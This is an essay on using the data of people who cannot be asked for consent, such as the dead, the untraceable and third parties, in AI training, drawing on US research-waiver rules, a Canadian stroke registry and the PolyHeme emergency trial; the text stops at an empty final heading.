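# Using the data of people who cannot be asked: consent waivers, collective governance and AI training

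## Consent and the people who cannot be asked

Informed consent is the agreement a person gives, freely and knowing what it involves, to something that would otherwise intrude on their body or private life. It has been a basic rule of medical research since the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after the Second World War in response to the experiments of Nazi doctors. The rule assumes that a researcher can find the person and that the person can answer, but often one or both of these assumptions are false. The patients in an old set of records may have died or moved away, a tissue sample may no longer carry a name, or there may be too many people to contact. Someone else then decides whether the work goes ahead. Ethics boards, parliaments, families, courts and regulators have all made this decision. Developers of AI models now face the same problem with a much larger group, because they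 train their models on text, images and records that people left behind for other reasons.

This case is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. In 2009 a woman writes on a public forum for carers about her father's illness. She mentions his first name, their town, the drugs he takes and the night he failed to recognise her, and she signs with a nickname. Her father never learns that the post exists. Some years later, after his death, she deletes her account. By then a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, has saved the thread, and the copy ends up in a training corpus, the text a language model learns from. Nobody asked for her consent, and nobody can now, because her email address was deleted with the account.

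*Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021), a study of language on the discussion site Reddit, acknowledges that the archive it used still contains posts that users deleted after collection. That archive, Pushshift, had gathered public Reddit posts for over a decade and made them available to anyone, without requiring a login. According to *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024), sharing data with anonymous parties in this way makes it practically impossible for users to exercise their legal right to deletion.

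### What consent does

Philosophers and ethicists list the purposes of consent differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives seven rationales for it, including protection and personal integrity. In *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research*, Dickert, Eyal and colleagues (2017) list seven functions, including transparency, control and public trust, and argue that when consent is impossible, researchers can often serve some of these functions by other means. For people who cannot be asked, most of what is at stake falls into four categories: permission, protection, respect and bargaining.

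Permission is the most basic. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, describes consent as waiving a right, which turns an act that would have wronged someone into one that does not. If someone has no right to waive, their consent is not needed. This may be why epidemiologists meet little objection when they study medical records without consent, as long as they keep the records confidential. The forum post involves two kinds of rights. *Rethinking AI data*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, sorts data under EU law into five regimes, and the post falls into two of them. It is copyrighted content because the woman wrote it, and personal data because it concerns her and her father, so a copyright licence would not settle the privacy question.

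Consent also protects people from harm, because they can decline a risk and they know things about themselves that a committee does not. Dickert and colleagues give the example of an interview about past drug use or abuse, which a participant may know in advance would be traumatic. Consent offers less protection when the research uses only records. In studies of anonymised health records, the main danger is a security breach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few patients could judge how likely that is. Good computer security and strict laws protect them better than consent would.

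Consent still matters when the risk of harm is low. In 1963 researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. The researchers argued afterwards that this posed no serious risk. O'Neil answers that the patients still had a right to decide what happened to their bodies. Respecting people includes telling them what is going on, which has value even when nobody asks for their agreement. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* (O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which many people want to know that they are in a study even if researchers don't need their consent. Once they know, they can raise concerns, and some can leave.

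Neither list of seven includes bargaining. In medicine, O'Neil writes, many ethicists and members of ethics boards worry that payment makes consent less voluntary. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that companies acquire valuable data through billions of small exchanges of data for a service, and that the individual has almost no leverage in any of them. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* describes patients as being in a similar take-it-or-leave-it position. The platform, by contrast, does bargain. Reddit's rules, which *PETLP* (2025) quotes, forbid anyone to train a model on Reddit content without Reddit's explicit consent, and name makers of large language models among its main licensees. Yet the posts belong to the users under Reddit's own terms, according to the *German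 Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark*.

### Who cannot be asked, and who could stand in

Unreachable people are those whose consent nobody can practicably obtain. They may be dead, unidentifiable, untraceable, unable to decide for themselves or too numerous to contact, or they may appear only in data that somebody else supplied. A person or body acting in their place can do more for some of them than for others.

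Arrangements are best developed for people who are unable to decide, such as young children and adults with advanced dementia. A surrogate, usually a relative, gives permission, which normally counts only as long as the patient does not object. Relatives can also say what the patient cares about, and some patients write a research directive while they are still able to. An ethics board oversees the risk. Surrogate permission is hardest to justify for someone who has never been competent. O'Neil finds it puzzling how a parent could waive a child's right not to bear risks for the benefit of others, even though small risks of this kind cause little controversy in practice.

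Some patients are conscious but too ill to weigh a decision. In the British HEAT-PPCI trial, doctors randomly assigned people having a heart attack to one of two standard anti-clotting drugs within minutes of their arrival, without asking them first. Dickert and colleagues think a brief explanation and a chance to say no would still have been worthwhile. Patients would have had transparency and some control, even though they could not have made a considered decision to take part.

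The dead occasionally leave instructions, and their relatives can report their wishes. Relatives also have a stake of their own, since a record of a hereditary illness describes them too. It is less clear that anyone can give permission on a dead person's behalf. Some countries take organs for transplant under an opt-out, a rule that allows a use unless the person objects. This is also called presumed consent, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows to be ambiguous. It can mean that the dead person silently agreed, but silence is poor evidence of agreement. It can also mean that they would have agreed if asked, which is a guess about them rather than something they did.

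People cannot be asked about the use of their data if no one can tell whose data they are. Anonymity, meaning that no one can reasonably identify a person from the data, does give some protection. But much research data is only pseudonymised, which means that a code replaces the name. Someone who holds the key, or enough other information, can sometimes identify the person and may then also be able to ask them. When the person cannot be identified, a patients' group can still speak and negotiate for people with the same disease in general, but no payment will reach the right individual.

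An untraceable person has a name, or at least a nickname, but no working address. She may still turn up. A woman who posted on a forum, for example, could come across her own sentences and recognise them. An organisation could therefore hold money for her or keep open a way for her to object.

When there are too many people to contact, each of them could answer if asked, but asking them all would cost too much. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found 14.7 million small web domains in a single sample of crawled text, so writing even to the site owners, let alone to everyone who wrote the text, would take millions of letters. Notifying people is cheaper than asking for their consent. O'Rourke and colleagues list emails, flyers and posters among the ways to tell people about trials that run without their consent. A body that represents a million people may also bargain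 better than any of them could alone.

Anyone deciding for people who cannot be asked would need to know what those people want, and AI developers may be bad at guessing. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be free to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, while among practitioners 64% were against and 31% in favour. The respondents came from mailing lists and social media and were mostly European, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between the groups is wide.

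Third parties who appear in other people's data, such as the woman's father, are the hardest to provide for. Whatever she agreed to when she joined the forum, she had no obvious standing to agree for him. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) makes the same point about group messages: the data concern several people, but the law treats consent as an individual's to give. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adds people whom cameras record in public places and smart homes. A developer can protect third parties by removing names. Notifying them is harder, because the person who wrote about them is often the only link to them. *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy* concludes that once one person's choices expose others, people need to manage their data rights together.

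One post can involve several of these problems. The daughter is untraceable, her father is both dead and a third party, and both belong to a group too large to contact. Paying authors might benefit the daughter but would do nothing for her father, who would benefit more than she would if names were removed.

### How developers train a foundation model

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the public web the largest source of text for training language models, and much of that text comes through Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).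 The archive leaves out pages behind a login, but it could include a public carers' forum.

Before developers use this material, they strip out menus and code, discard pages that fail simple quality tests, and remove duplicates. Wettig and colleagues began one experiment with 1.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), kept 200 billion after cleaning, and trained a small model on 29 billion of those. The largest models use trillions. The researchers also sorted the cleaned text into 24 topics, including health, and 24 formats, including comment sections and discussion forums. They then looked for the mixture that would best prepare a model for MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and found that it had a larger share of health pages, among other changes. A page about an illness can therefore be more useful to a developer than an average page.

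During training, software gives a language model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. After an enormous number of these corrections, the parameters capture general patterns of language, many facts, and some passages that the model can reproduce. Further training on sample answers and human ratings turns the model into a usable assistant. Image models learn from captioned pictures, and medical models from scans or patient histories, but they too learn by correcting errors over a very large collection.

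Agreeing to a single medical study is different from agreeing to AI training, because the study has a question, a team and an end date, and a committee can read the plan and ask what might go wrong. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that ordinary consent depends on the use being specific, foreseeable and reversible, and that generative AI undermines all three conditions. In their example, a voice actor allows a company to use recordings for audiobook narration, and the resulting model can later produce a political endorsement in the same voice. Withdrawing consent afterwards has little effect on a model that has already learned from the recordings. A stroke study also mostly serves later stroke patients, who resemble the people in the data, whereas people with no connection to a carers' forum will draft contracts or do their homework with a language model trained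 on its posts.

The contrast between medical research and AI training is one of degree. Since 2018, US rules have let people who give blood in a trial authorise its use in later research that nobody has yet designed. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) quotes consent wording as loose as "agree for future research on health and disease". That wording at least limits the research to health. Developers of brain models, however, can combine decades of public datasets that different teams collected for different purposes, which makes it hard to connect the terms of the original consent with what the finished model does.

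### Five questions for every case

Arrangements for deciding on behalf of unreachable people vary a good deal, and the same five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who decides? In medical research it is usually an ethics board, a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States its name is an institutional review board, or IRB. An ethics board can grant a consent waiver, a decision that a study may proceed without the consent it would normally need. With the forum post, the operators of the crawler decided first, and then the staff who put the corpus together.

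2. By what authority over the absent? A parliament can point to an election, a relative to kinship, an ethics board to the law that set it up. The forum's terms of use may have given the site some rights over the woman's words, but her father never accepted them.

3. Within what limits of risk and purpose? US rules for ordinary research allow a waiver only at minimal risk, which means harm or discomfort no likelier or greater than in daily life or routine examinations. They also demand impracticability: researchers could not practicably do the study if they had to get consent. Whoever copied the forum post applied neither test and had no particular purpose in mind.

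4. With what notice and chance to refuse? An opt-out is of use only to people who hear about it in time. Website owners can publish a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away, but Pistilli and Trevelin note that it has no legal force, and in any case the file is the owner's to write. Someone who posts on the site has no say in it.

5. With what return and redress? Return is whatever comes back to the people in the data, such as money, better treatment or free use of the product. Redress is what they can get when something goes wrong, for instance a correction, a deletion or compensation. Suppose a model one day repeats the woman's account of her father's last months. She would have to find out, show that the words were hers after deleting the account that proved it, and then find a company with a duty to answer her.

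## Consent waivers for research on records: the Canadian stroke registry and the US rules

A consent waiver for research on records usually depends on whether asking for consent would be impracticable, and an ethics board often has to rely on the researchers' judgment about that. A group studying strokes in Canada had better evidence, because they first tried asking patients for consent and counted the results.

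### A stroke registry that asked for consent

The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network started in 2001 to find out how well hospitals were treating stroke patients. It did not test drugs or change anyone's care. Even so, research nurses could enrol a patient only with written consent from the patient or a relative.

Tu, Willison and colleagues (2004) reported in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* that 39.3% of 4,285 eligible patients enrolled in the first phase and 50.6% of 2,823 in the second. Patients who did not enroll had not necessarily refused. According to Sunnybrook, the Toronto hospital where Jack Tu worked, some went home or died before they could consent, and others did not understand the language.

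The patients who enrolled were also much less ill. Among them, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not enrol. If half of all patients enrol, the overall death rate is about 14%, roughly twice the rate in the registry. A hospital that enrolled more of its very ill patients could therefore have appeared to provide worse care than other hospitals.

Seeking consent cost about C$500,000 over the first two years, or very roughly C$160 for each of the 3,100 or so patients who enrolled in the two phases.

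A board can use figures like these to check whether requiring consent is "impracticable". It can ask how many eligible people the study would reach, how much they would differ from the rest in ways that matter, and how much asking for consent would cost. But the researchers could compare death rates only because they knew whether the missing patients had died, so measuring the harm done by a consent requirement takes some data about people who never consented.

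Enrolment varied considerably between hospitals, which suggests that recruitment practice explains part of the shortfall. Before giving up on consent, a board could reasonably ask whether better staffing would fix the problem. Ontario instead included the stroke registry in a list of registries that may receive patient records without consent, set out in regulations under its 2004 health privacy law. Sunnybrook reports that researchers had welcomed Tu's findings and that privacy advocates were less enthusiastic.

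Consent is especially hard to obtain in stroke research because a stroke can take away the ability to give it. *Selection bias in clinical stroke trials depending on ability to consent* compared patients who could consent with patients who could not. Those who could not were older, had more severe strokes and had been less independent beforehand. They also had more infections and were more likely to die. The ability to consent also varied with the part of the brain affected, probably because some strokes impair speech or consciousness.

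Research on other conditions has found less striking effects. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records*, reviewed 17 studies with 161,604 eligible patients, of whom 66.9% agreed to the use of their records. Participants differed from non-participants, but in no consistent direction. The review therefore doesn't support a blanket claim that requiring consent ruins a study, but researchers also can't correct for the bias in advance, because they don't know its direction. A board would learn more from a small pilot among the patients in question than from general claims based on the literature.

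### The five conditions for a US waiver

Many US federal departments share the Common Rule, a regulation on research with human subjects. Its general waiver allows an ethics board to waive consent only after the board finds and documents that a study meets five conditions. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed all five in June 2026.

The study must involve no more than minimal risk, measured against the risks of daily life, which change over time. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) advised the US health department. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) predicts that AI research on existing data would probably count as minimal risk, because collecting and using data has become part of everyday life. On that reasoning, the more data companies gather about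 people, the easier it becomes for researchers to use those people's data without asking.

The researchers must also show that they could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver. It is not enough that asking for consent would be impracticable, so a team that could ask everyone but would find it tedious does not obviously qualify.

Researchers who want records that identify people must need them in that form. For example, a team linking stroke charts to death certificates from later years needs names or numbers to match the two, but after the matching a code would be enough. This condition, the newest of the five, dates from the 2018 version of the rule.

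The waiver must not adversely affect the rights and welfare of the people concerned, which is a vague requirement. It would presumably rule out a study that broke a promise, such as a clinic's written assurance that nobody would use its files for research. A related, much firmer clause applies when researchers have asked someone for broad consent to future research on identifiable records or samples. If the person refused, no board may waive consent for that use. A board can still consider a waiver for people who gave no answer.

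Finally, researchers must give people additional pertinent information afterwards, "whenever appropriate". This is the only one of the five conditions that might let people find out that the study took place. Psychologists who deceive volunteers in an experiment meet it by explaining the deception at the end. A team with a million old charts could publish a notice or write to the patients, but the board decides whether that would be appropriate. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, omits both this condition and the one on identifiable records from its summary of the waiver.

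Under the US rules, a review board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no tie to the institution. No member has to come from the group whose records are being studied. Boards that regularly review research on vulnerable groups must consider including someone who has worked with those groups, but they don't have to include one.

For certain listed kinds of minimal-risk research, the board's chair or one experienced member can approve a study alone, and only a rejection has to go to the full board. SACHRP thought that AI research on existing records would qualify for this expedited review. If so, one reviewer could lawfully waive consent for everyone in a hospital's database.

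### Whether cost counts

The regulation does not define "practicably", and SACHRP reported in 2013 that boards struggle to interpret the conditions for a full waiver. In 2008 the committee had advised that practicability should not depend solely on convenience, cost or speed. It wanted researchers to show, for example, that requiring consent would undermine the science or that contacting people would itself cause harm. Contacting the patients in a coded dataset requires someone to re-identify them first. Canada's national policy on research ethics similarly defines impracticability as a hardship that jeopardises the conduct of the research, not mere inconvenience.

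Allowing cost to justify a consent waiver would favor the largest projects, because anyone who collects enough records will find it too expensive to contact the people in them. Researchers who want cost to count still have a fair point, since a study that would spend its whole budget on letters asking for consent will never happen.

The Canadian figures suggest that bias is a stronger reason for a waiver than cost. Seeking consent was a burden at C$160 a patient, but the network paid it, and the registry still missed about three quarters of the deaths (again supposing that half the patients enrolled). That bias would support a waiver even if asking had been free. A researcher who cites only cost, with no evidence that consenting patients would differ from the others, has a much weaker case.

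The same test now applies to many studies of drugs and medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, regulates these studies regardless of who funds them. Its regulations used to allow research without consent only in narrow circumstances, such as life-threatening emergencies. In December 2023 the agency adopted a consent waiver for minimal-risk clinical investigations. The waiver's conditions match the Common Rule's, including the one on identifiable data. A company testing diagnostic software on stored scans can therefore seek a waiver on much the same terms as a university.

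### Research that needs no waiver

The five conditions for a waiver do not apply to much of the research on records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines a human subject as a living individual, so the rule does not cover records of the dead unless they also identify someone alive.

The rule applies only to research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It normally doesn't cover a company that trains a model at its own expense, unless the work is a study that the FDA regulates.

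The work must also count as research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Some people argue that collecting data merely to train or check an algorithm does not meet this definition. SACHRP agreed, but only for algorithms that would never run on anything except the original dataset. The committee thought that if the developer means to use the algorithm on other people, the work resembles developing a diagnostic test and should have the same oversight.

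Research that the rule covers may still be exempt. Researchers can use identifiable private information without consent if it is publicly available. They can also use private records without consent if they record the information in a form that does not readily identify anyone, and do not contact or re-identify the people in them. Another exemption covers certain uses of health information that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already regulates.

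SACHRP doubted that these exemptions still make sense. People post on social media without expecting researchers to use what they write, and patients cannot be treated without having a medical record. A record with the name removed may become identifiable again when combined with other data, and AI can infer facts that a person never disclosed. The committee asked whether researchers could in effect create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the rules that protect real ones. The Common Rule commits federal departments to re-examine what "identifiable" means within a year, and at least every four years after that. In October 2022 SACHRP called this re-examination overdue. It concluded that much AI research complied with the regulations without adequately protecting people.

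The rule does not cover the 2009 post on the carers' forum. The father is dead, the post is public, and a company training a commercial model funds its own work. Any one of these facts could be enough for the company to use the information about his illness without a board's review.

### Harms that a board may not weigh

When a board does review a study, it weighs the risks to the subjects against the benefits, including the importance of the knowledge. Under section 46.111(a)(2), however, the risks it counts should not include the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

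There are good reasons for such a limit. Without it, a board could block a study of welfare fraud or school performance because its members disliked what the results might lead to. The members of a hospital's board may know a lot about consent forms and data security, but they have no special ability to predict the political effects of research.

SACHRP pointed out that the resulting calculation is lopsided because it includes benefits to society but not harms to it. For example, a board reviewing a model that learns from hospital records to predict who will fall ill may consider the lives that earlier diagnosis could save, but it is not supposed to consider the chance that insurers will use the predictions to turn people away. SACHRP expected most boards to read the limit as excluding harms to groups, such as profiling and the reinforcement of existing bias.

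This hardly matters for a stroke registry. The findings might embarrass a hospital, but the main danger to a patient is a leak, and a board can weigh that. With a powerful general-purpose model, one person's records contribute almost nothing, and the risk to that person from the training itself may be small. The most serious dangers come later, from what people do with the model or from its developers losing control of it. A board could argue that a released model is a product rather than "knowledge gained", and so consider some of these dangers, but on SACHRP's reading of current practice few would try. A board could therefore find minimal risk, waive consent and comply fully with the rule without ever discussing the later dangers, which many of the people in the data would have most wanted a say in.

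SACHRP preferred federal action to leaving all this to hospital boards. Many of the foreseeable harms extend well beyond any one institution, and if each made its own rules, some groups would be better protected than others. The committee recommended forums on how to protect the groups that AI research is likely to affect, and formal guidance so that the health department would consider harms to those groups when it funds AI projects.

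It also listed an existing local experiment, Stanford University's ethics and society review, which requires researchers to address the wider risks of a project before they receive certain grants. A separate panel considers those risks while researchers can still change the design. Because the review is a condition of funding, a company that doesn't need such a grant has no reason to submit to it.

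### Hospital records as training data

Epic, an American company whose software holds the patient records of many hospitals, pools de-identified copies of them in a database called Cosmos. Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify a record by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. After that, HIPAA no longer restricts the use of the record.

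In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on the Cosmos histories of 118 million patients. The models predict the next event in a medical history, such as a diagnosis, laboratory result or prescription, much as a language model predicts the next token of a text. By doing this repeatedly, a model can simulate how a patient's health might develop. Across 78 tasks, the models generally matched or beat systems built for a single task. Performance improved with scale, which gives developers a reason to include as many patients as they can.

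US research rules do not generally require consent for work on de-identified records like these. At the Canadian registry's cost per patient, asking 118 million people for consent would have come to around C$19 billion, which is clearly impracticable. But the registry's cost covered nurses who asked patients at the bedside. Epic also makes MyChart, a portal where many patients read their test results, and sending a message there costs almost nothing. Getting consent from everyone would still be impossible, because some patients have died and many would ignore the message. Telling living patients and recording their objections looks feasible, though. A hospital would have to record an objection before de-identifying the patient's chart, because afterwards it would struggle to find that chart.

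Waivers and exemptions also depend on researchers following the procedure. In November 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, an academic medical institution in New York, announced that unnamed individuals had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research. They did this without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that the data included medical record numbers, times of service, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no patient names, addresses or Social Security numbers. The data were at best pseudonymised, because hospital staff could use a record number to look up the patient, although an outsider could do little with the number alone.

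Weill Cornell learned of the incident on 6 September and published its notice on 5 November. It found no evidence of misuse, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. Even if the researchers had followed every rule, the patients might still have had no say, because SACHRP considers most AI research on records exempt or likely to get a waiver. But if the researchers had submitted an application, a reviewer could have asked which tools would receive the data and who ran them.

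### A rule under revision

The Common Rule may soon apply to less research, because the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is considering a revision. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* mentions wider exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities" and more flexible review of minor changes to a study. APLU (2026), an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage. HHS had not published a proposal by 20 September 2026, when Gill (2026) criticised the plan in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*.

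HHS wants to reduce the burden on researchers and boards, and the confusion over waivers suggests that some simplification would help. But if "low-risk" comes to include training AI on records, even fewer of these projects will need a waiver, and fewer reviewers will have a chance to question them.

The official reason for the change, which Gill quotes, is that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". SACHRP made much the same argument in 2022, but it wanted HHS to reconsider whether the exemptions protect people well enough. HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025.

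## Emergency trials without consent: community consultation in the PolyHeme trial

Researchers can get a consent waiver for research on records only if the risk is minimal. A separate US rule lets them test treatments that could kill people on patients who have not consented, if they first consult the community those patients will come from. AI developers could hold a similar consultation before they train a model on the words of people they can't ask. Emergency medicine has thirty years of experience with community consultation, and the best-known case is a mid-2000s trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute.

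### The emergency exception

Someone bleeding heavily after a car crash can't consider a consent form, their relatives may be an hour away, and nobody could have known beforehand who would crash. If researchers always needed consent, doctors would have to keep treating such patients with methods that nobody had properly tested. The FDA therefore adopted 21 CFR 50.24 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, in 1996. In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) count more than 40 trials under this exception, with over 45,000 patients.

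An ethics board can approve such a trial only if a doctor with no other part in the study agrees that it meets the conditions. The main ones are, in order:

1. The patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and doctors need valid evidence about what works.
2. Consent is not feasible. The patients are too ill to give it, treatment has to start before anyone can reach a legal representative, and researchers cannot tell in advance who will need it.
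3. Taking part offers the patient a prospect of direct benefit. Animal studies and other earlier work must support this, and the risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition and the usual treatment.
4. The researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise. They must still use whatever time they have to look for a representative who can consent or, failing that, a relative who can object.
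5. The researchers or the board consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come.
6. The researchers tell those communities about the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before the trial. Afterwards they publish the results and the demographic make-up of the patients.
7. An independent committee monitors the data.
8. Someone tells each patient, or a representative or relative, at the earliest feasible opportunity, and explains that the patient can leave the trial without penalty. If the patient has died, the family should still hear about it where feasible.

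Nothing in the rule obliges a board to do what the community wants.

### The blood substitute

Most American ambulances carry no blood, because it is hard to store and has to match the patient. Paramedics give salt water instead, which replaces lost fluid but cannot carry enough oxygen. PolyHeme, which Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin, could carry oxygen, was compatible with every blood group and could be stored for a year.

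In the trial, paramedics randomly gave badly bleeding patients either salt water or PolyHeme. At the hospital, patients in the salt-water group received blood if they needed it. Those in the PolyHeme group kept receiving it instead of blood, for up to six units or twelve hours. Hospital staff tried to get consent after patients arrived, but patients remained in the study unless they or a representative formally withdrew. About 30 trauma centres in 18 states enrolled 714 patients.

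Goodman (2004), in *Nonconsensual science*, describes how the Loyola centre in Chicago tried to reach residents. Its staff met local officials, left information packs in schools and churches, set up a website and a phone line, and held two-hour public meetings. On average, between zero and five people came to each meeting. Some objected to receiving an unapproved product without their consent, but most were positive, and some were investors.

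Duke University Hospital in North Carolina held meetings over several weeks and reported that most attendees approved. Duke Health announced in *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital* (2005) that some patients might receive PolyHeme for up to 12 hours, while the others would get blood if they needed it. Duke did not state explicitly that the first group would go without blood that the hospital had in stock, though a careful reader could infer it.

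To refuse in advance, a person had to ask for a wristband printed with "I decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study" and keep wearing it. Senator Charles Grassley (2006), who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, told the FDA he doubted that any centre had given the public a meaningful warning, and pointed out that the trial could also enrol people who were only travelling through one of the 18 states involved. About 50 people opted out in the Richmond area of Virginia, according to Pamela DiSalvo Lepley of Virginia Commonwealth University, whose medical centre enrolled 43 patients. Roughly a million people lived in the area, so if even one in a hundred would have refused, 10,000 people needed a wristband.

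### The dispute over the hospital phase

Three bioethicists, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, supported trials without consent and accepted the ambulance phase of this one. But in an open letter to ethics boards, which Grassley forwarded to the FDA, they objected to continuing the trial without consent in the hospital. The exception to consent applies only when available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. That was true in the ambulance, which carried only salt water, but the hospital had blood, the standard treatment. The bioethicists thought it reasonable to compare PolyHeme with blood, since nobody knew which was better, but only in patients who had consented.

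Northfield disagreed. Its spokeswoman told Agres, in *Controversial blood trial continues*, that a growing body of evidence linked early transfusions to harmful effects on the immune system, which would make blood unsatisfactory too. Kipnis and his colleagues had already answered this argument, and they seem to be right. Every treatment has some risks, so if "unsatisfactory" means less than perfect, the exception would cover almost any emergency patient.

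They also asked why a city hospital would withhold blood for twelve hours, and suspected that the trial was designed around the needs of wounded soldiers who cannot be evacuated. The median journey to hospital in the trial took 26 minutes. If they were right, civilians in Chicago and Durham bore any extra risk of the hospital phase to benefit soldiers.

Several boards had noticed the problem and refused to approve the trial. Under the rule, a board that refuses must give its reasons in writing to the investigator and the sponsor, and the sponsor must pass them on to the FDA and to other boards considering the study. Kipnis and his colleagues could not confirm that anyone had formally reported the problem to the FDA or warned the other boards.

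Of the 349 patients who received PolyHeme, 46 died (13.2%), against 36 of the 365 in the control group (9.9%). This difference could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the figures are compatible with anything from one fewer death per hundred patients on PolyHeme to eight more. PolyHeme never won approval, and *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, a review of blood substitutes, attributes this partly to the trial's design. Patients on PolyHeme went 14.1 hours on average before a transfusion, compared with 1.5 hours for the others, but this proved little because the protocol withheld blood from them. Withholding blood was also the part of the trial that most clearly needed consent.

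### Who hears about a trial

Triner, Jacoby and colleagues surveyed 497 patients and visitors in an emergency department in Albany, New York, while the PolyHeme trial was running (*Exception from Informed Consent Enrollment in Emergency Medical Research*, 2008). Only 8% knew about the trial, and 4% could name a risk or a benefit. Glenn McGee, one of the researchers, told Agres that this was still twice the level of awareness found in any other region with a survey.

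A later trial, PAMPer, tested plasma in air ambulances. Its organisers publicised it through radio, newspapers, phone calls, YouTube videos and flyers. For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (2020), Campwala, Guyette and colleagues interviewed 93 patients and relatives from the Pittsburgh site. None recalled hearing about the trial beforehand, and none had known that they could opt out. The interviews took place about three and a half years after enrolment, so some people may have forgotten. But the publicity had ended before the first patient was enrolled in 2014, and enrolment went on until 2017, which probably made people less likely to know about the trial.

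In *Community consultation and public disclosure*, Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026) describe a recent and more elaborate effort, for a trial of two sedatives that doctors commonly use before inserting a breathing tube into a critically ill patient. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. Another 156 people attended town halls, and 82, most of whom had experience of critical illness, joined small discussion groups. On average, each site used 139 staff hours and spent about $18,800. The trial's social media advertisements were viewed more than 1.2 million times, but some people presumably saw them more than once, and the count doesn't show how many would remember the trial if they needed emergency care two years later.

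### Who approves, and of what

Approval depends a good deal on the question people are asked. Feldman and colleagues collected the surveys that trial organisers had sent to the FDA, covering 27 trials and 42,448 people. Some organisers phoned people at random. Others used convenience samples, asking whoever was easy to reach, for instance at a community fair.

| What people approved of | Random sample | Convenience sample | All |
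|---|---|---|---|
| The trial taking place in their community | 80.6% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
| Their own enrolment | 70.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| A relative's enrolment | 73.3% | 65.9% | 68.6% |
| Emergency research without consent, in principle | 68.2% | 53.8% | 58.4% |

The wording varied between trials and even between sites, so small differences mean little. But an organiser could probably get a high figure by asking people at a fair about "the community".

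The survey respondents also differed from the patients enrolled in the trials. African Americans made up 16.7% of US respondents but 29.3% of patients of known race enrolled at US sites. Men made up 42.9% of respondents but 65.6% of patients. On most questions, groups with a larger share of African Americans or of men were less likely to approve. Feldman and colleagues warn against applying this group-level finding to individuals, but it suggests that surveys of people who matched the patients in race and sex would have found less support.

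In the sedative trial, 92% of those surveyed either agreed with going ahead without consent or were indifferent. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two groups. The trial also compared familiar drugs and added little risk, whereas *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* (2025) describes the emergency exception as well suited to new products that carry more than minimal risk. Canadians were more cautious about alternatives to prior consent in emergency trauma research. *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* (2026) reports a national survey of 1,000 adults in which 40% found such models acceptable outright, 36% said it would depend on things like the risk and the severity of the injury, and 23% were opposed.

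People who have been through a trial are mostly content with it. In Pittsburgh, 90.3% of the 93 patients and relatives interviewed were glad of the enrolment, and 88.2% agreed with enrolment without consent. Eight would have opted out if they had known how. Agreement with enrolment without consent rose to 94.6% when the interviewers explained that plasma had improved survival, and fell to 79.6% when they asked people to imagine that it had not. Researchers cannot know the result when they enrol someone, so approval that depends on it is a weak justification for enrolling them.

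The people who agreed to talk may also have been more contented than those who didn't. Campwala and colleagues interviewed about a quarter of the living patients for whom they had accurate contact details, and 44% of the relatives they could have reached. For only nine of the relatives interviewed, the patient had died.

### What consultation adds

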